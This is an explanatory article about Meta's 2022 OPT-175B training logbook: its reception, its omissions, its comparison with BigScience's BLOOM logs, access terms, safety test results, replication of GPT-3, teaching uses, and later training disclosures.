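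Meta's LLaMA developers estimated in 2023 that their whole project had used 2,638 MWh and emitted 1,015 tons of CO2 equivalent. The final training runs of their four models used 777 MWh of that, less than a third. The project total is rough, because they based it on 2,048 GPUs running for about five months, which would use about 3,300 MWh by their own formula.

In 2025, Morrison and colleagues published an account of a model's footprint that included its development runs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites it as evidence that such runs can make up at least half of the total, but leaves them out of its own estimates. Outside estimates of the final run can also be far off. The same paper's method gave 220 tons for BLOOM, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

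## Why was the logbook seen as unusually transparent, and what does it leave out?

The logbook stood out in 2022 because it recorded crashes, abandoned attempts and improvised fixes, which companies that train large models rarely publish. BigScience, the international group behind BLOOM, had been publishing training notes since 2021, so the logbook was not the first public record of its kind. The logbook omits some basic facts, including the name of the company whose machines Meta rented.

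### Meta's reasons

In its announcement, Meta AI tied the release to publication recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, and to governance advice that NIST, the US standards institute, had issued in March 2022. Zhang and colleagues cited both in their paper and wrote that they wanted to be "fully accountable for the development lifecycle of OPT-175B".

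They also wanted to show how much human work it takes to keep a large run going when the hardware or the training itself becomes unstable. They suggested that other researchers generally leave this out because they cannot run controlled tests of changes made partway through without spending far more on computing. A full-length control run for a single change would have occupied OPT's cluster for another 34 days and cost about $2 million at the logbook's hourly price. Without such a test, researchers cannot prove that a fix that seemed to work actually did, and it is easier not to mention it.

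That explanation is charitable, because companies that sell access to their models also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. The Hacker News user nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks for training these models that developers seldom publish.

Neither the OPT paper nor Meta's announcement gives the total staff hours, so readers have to estimate them from the logbook entries.

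### Reactions in 2022

An MIT Technology Review article, which Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, called the release an "unprecedented move for Big Tech". It quoted Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who often criticizes how companies build language models, as applauding the transparency. The article also said the training ran "nonstop" from October 2021 to January 2022, but hardware failures alone stopped run 12 about twice a day.

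Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source group EleutherAI, called the logbook's release "unprecedented (to my knowledge) and very welcome" in IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022). Sameer Singh, who studies language models at the University of California, Irvine, thought the information about the training process might prove more useful to researchers than the model itself. He hoped such openness would become normal, according to UC Irvine's extract from the article.

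The Batch, a machine-learning newsletter, recommended the logbook in *GPT-Free* as a "rare look" at a large project and a corrective to the popular image of programmers calmly debating the nature of intelligence. On Hacker News, axg11 credited Meta for publishing it when "the reality is so messy", and guessed that other teams also change parts of the algorithm mid-run without reporting it. Another reader there replied "Honestly, no" when asked for highlights.

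Several commentators pointed out what Meta stood to gain. TNW's *Meta’s free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* (2022) observed that outside experts would look for flaws and fixes without Meta having to pay them, and that the release might soften criticism of the company's secrecy. *GPT-Free* saw the release as an attempt to attract talent and a rebuke to OpenAI, which had kept GPT-3's code private. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* also expected the release to help Meta recruit young scientists. Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's AI research labs, acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that many groups at the company wanted to use the model commercially.

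These motives help explain why Meta was willing to publish an unflattering record of a model that it didn't yet sell and that its researchers considered "premature for commercial deployment", though they don't make the logbook less informative.

### Was it a first?

Meta AI claimed to be the first to release both a trained model of this size and the code to train and use it. The size matters because EleutherAI had released a trained model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022, as *GPT-Free* noted. TNW wrote that no other company had ever given this much access to a large language model, a claim that did not cover groups other than companies.

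The claim that OPT was first is weaker for training notes. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, lists one from BigScience under 2021, before OPT. It covers a failed FP16 trial by BigScience, a group started by the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* links to the training curves.

BigScience went further with the 176-billion-parameter model that became BLOOM. Training began on 11 March 2022, nearly eight weeks before Meta's announcement, and the first entries in BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) date from the same day. The project's main page, BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, gave readers a command for following the training log, which the group updated online every hour. The page also linked to the specifications, the training script and written chronicles of the run.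 BigScience (2022) invited the public to follow progress on Twitter and to download intermediate checkpoints.

| | OPT-175B | BigScience's 176B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | November 2021 to January 2022 | March to July 2022 |
| Written notes published | May 2022, about four months after the run | During the run |
| Training curves | In the paper | Online from the first day |
| Model weights | By request, for non-commercial research | Public checkpoints during training |
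| Machines | Unnamed cloud provider | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer |

Zhang and colleagues knew about this work, since a footnote in their paper links to BigScience's training curves. A reader in the Hacker News thread recommended an older example from another field, OpenAI's 2019 paper on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. That paper includes a ten-month log of how the developers adapted the system as the game changed.

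OPT's logbook was the first on ML Engineering's list to cover the training of a language model of GPT-3's size through to the end. When Meta published it, BigScience's 176B run still had about two months left, and BigScience's earlier large trial had failed. The logbook also came from a large company that could have kept it private.

### What the logbook leaves out

The logbook records what the engineers decided, but it cannot show which of several simultaneous changes rescued a run. Other omissions were Meta's choice.

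The owner of the machines appears in the logbook only as "CSP", for cloud service provider. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, worked out that it was Microsoft Azure. In the second logbook, for the smaller models, the same tools have names containing "azure", such as "fixmyazure", where the main logbook has "cloud". The main logbook also contains Azure-specific terms, such as "blobs" for stored files.

This is strong evidence of the provider's identity, and it also suggests that someone edited the main logbook before release and overlooked the smaller one. If so, Meta published a lightly edited version, and outsiders cannot tell what else changed. The omission also matters to engineers, who would need to know whose cluster it was to work out whether OPT's high failure rate came from the chips, the network or the provider's management of them.

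The notes are also not enough to recreate the model exactly. In the Hacker News discussion, dekhn argued that this would require a system that recorded every detail of the computation and replayed it. Another team could probably meet a looser standard of reproducibility by training a model that performs about as well, and the code would be more useful for that than the logbook. Zhang and colleagues called the metaseq repository the "final source of truth" on many implementation details.

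### Who could use the model

Anyone could read the logbook and download the smaller models, but Meta required an application for OPT-175B, the largest. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply to use it, but only for non-commercial work. According to *GPT-Free*, Meta excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data. Leahy said that these conditions fell "short of truly open", and Singh suspected they had less to do with preventing harm than Meta claimed.

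By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). An approved institution could cover several applicants, so these numbers do not give an acceptance rate.

Researchers with permission to use OPT-175B still needed expensive hardware. Meta's code required 16 V100 GPUs to run the model, which TNW (2022) estimated would cost about $400,000. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wanted to use OPT-175B but told IEEE Spectrum that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure". TNW also concluded from the logbook that small laboratories could not afford so many crashes and restarts. The notes were therefore the part of the release that most researchers could use, which supports Singh's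 view of their value.

### Safety testing

Published descriptions of the logbook cover hardware, settings, data and loss curves, and none of them mentions safety testing. Meta reported its safety tests in the paper, and the results were mostly unfavourable:

- **Toxic text.** The team gave the model 10,000 prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM.
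- **Stereotypes.** On a test that measures how strongly a model prefers stereotyped sentences, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 67.2, where lower is better. A second test found the two models about equal.
- **Hate speech.** OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. With a few examples to learn from and three possible answers, it scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.67.

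Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data made the model both more toxic and better at detecting toxicity. They knew of methods for reducing toxic output but chose not to apply them, because their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3. Someone studying how that choice affected the model would need the paper as well as the logbook.

### Did OPT-175B replicate GPT-3?

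OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on tasks without worked examples, so the doubts concern tasks that include them. OpenAI named its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* after the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples, so a replica should above all match GPT-3 on this kind of task.

The OPT paper is inconsistent about how OPT's performance compares with GPT-3's. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the main text that the two model families performed similarly on average, but in a chart caption that OPT "lags behind" GPT-3 when given one or a few examples. One researcher, whose study of how GPT-3-like models spread had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, later wrote that reexamining the question would probably change that verdict.

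Differences in testing may account for part of the gap between OPT's scores and GPT-3's. On one reading-comprehension test where OPT did badly, Meta's team could not reproduce OpenAI's published score for GPT-3 even when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid API.

Under-training is a less convincing explanation. Soumith Chintala, a Meta engineer, agreed in an interview with the Latent Space podcast that OPT had probably seen too little data for its size. But GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, so too little data would have held both models back.

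OPT-175B closely copied GPT-3's design but did not fully match its results. That shortfall hardly matters to engineers who read the logbook to learn about failing nodes, but it matters more to anyone who wonders whether the emergency cuts to the learning rate made the finished model worse. Readers cannot determine this from the logbook because there was no second run for comparison.

### Use in teaching

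Within months of its release, people were using the logbook as an example of how to keep notes. A participant in an online course by fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, shared it in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* after the instructor stressed the importance of recording experiments. BigScience's engineers cited the difficulties Meta disclosed with OPT as further evidence against training very large models in FP16.

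The most thorough use of the logbook is in a 2026 course on machine-learning operations, the work of building and running machine-learning systems. Its chapter *Infrastructure and platforms for training* contrasts models that train in three minutes with one that needs 33 days, and uses OPT-175B as its example throughout. It introduces a lesson on testing with the runs that the team wasted on a software bug. The chapter recommends starting a short job, saving a checkpoint, stopping, and resuming in a new process to check that the optimizer's averages and the position in the data survive. It also recommends a brief trial on real data before any long run.

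Entries such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps" lead into a discussion of recovery, where the advice includes killing parts of a test job to see whether it restarts. The warning about idle nodes introduces a section on cost, where the advice is to start with a small model, a small slice of data and a single cheap GPU.

The chapter also explains why the team needed a written diary when software was already plotting its results. The plots showed changes in the loss, but not an engineer's reasons for lowering the learning rate or abandoning a run.

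The logbook is useful for learning what goes wrong on a large cluster and how people respond, but it is a poor guide to which settings to choose. Lockwood's *LLM training at scale* recommends it as a source on operations because it details errors and the measures taken against them.

### Training records since OPT

Meta does not appear to have published another training logbook. ML Engineering's list of logbooks, dated February 2024, includes no others from Meta, including for Llama models. The list relies partly on reader suggestions and predates Llama 3, so it may omit other Meta logbooks, especially later ones.

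For Llama 3, Meta published failure totals instead of a logbook. According to Tom's Hardware, GPU problems caused 58.7 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions to the largest model's training. This breaks down failures better than the OPT paper does, but it does not show what the engineers tried, in what order, or what they thought was happening.

Meta's newer open models would be harder to document in this way. In August 2026 the company released Glimmer, a series of smaller models trained by distillation, which means they learned from a larger model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the larger model, Muse Spark, is proprietary. Even a complete diary of Glimmer's training would leave out Muse Spark's development.

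Other developers have since published records of their training runs. ML Engineering's list includes logs for GLM-130B and for IDEFICS, a 2023 Hugging Face model that handles both images and text. Bloomberg's paper on its financial language model has a section describing the model's training.

More recently, Marin published a report on what its engineers called a "Bad Spike". Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) opens with the complaint that research reports "only show what worked". Hugging Face promised to cover late-night debugging, loss spikes and a bug in its tensor-parallel code. The OPT team had also lost some early runs to problems in its tensor-parallel code.

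Such accounts remain rare, and many developers do not disclose even basic facts. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. For more than 40 per cent, they found no public sign of which chips the developers had used for training.

Some industry leaders want developers to share less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for protecting "algorithmic secrets" in AI research. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka responded on 1 December 2026 in a note listed in *Blog and Notes* (2026). The note discusses how much the leading models have gained from publicly shared research.
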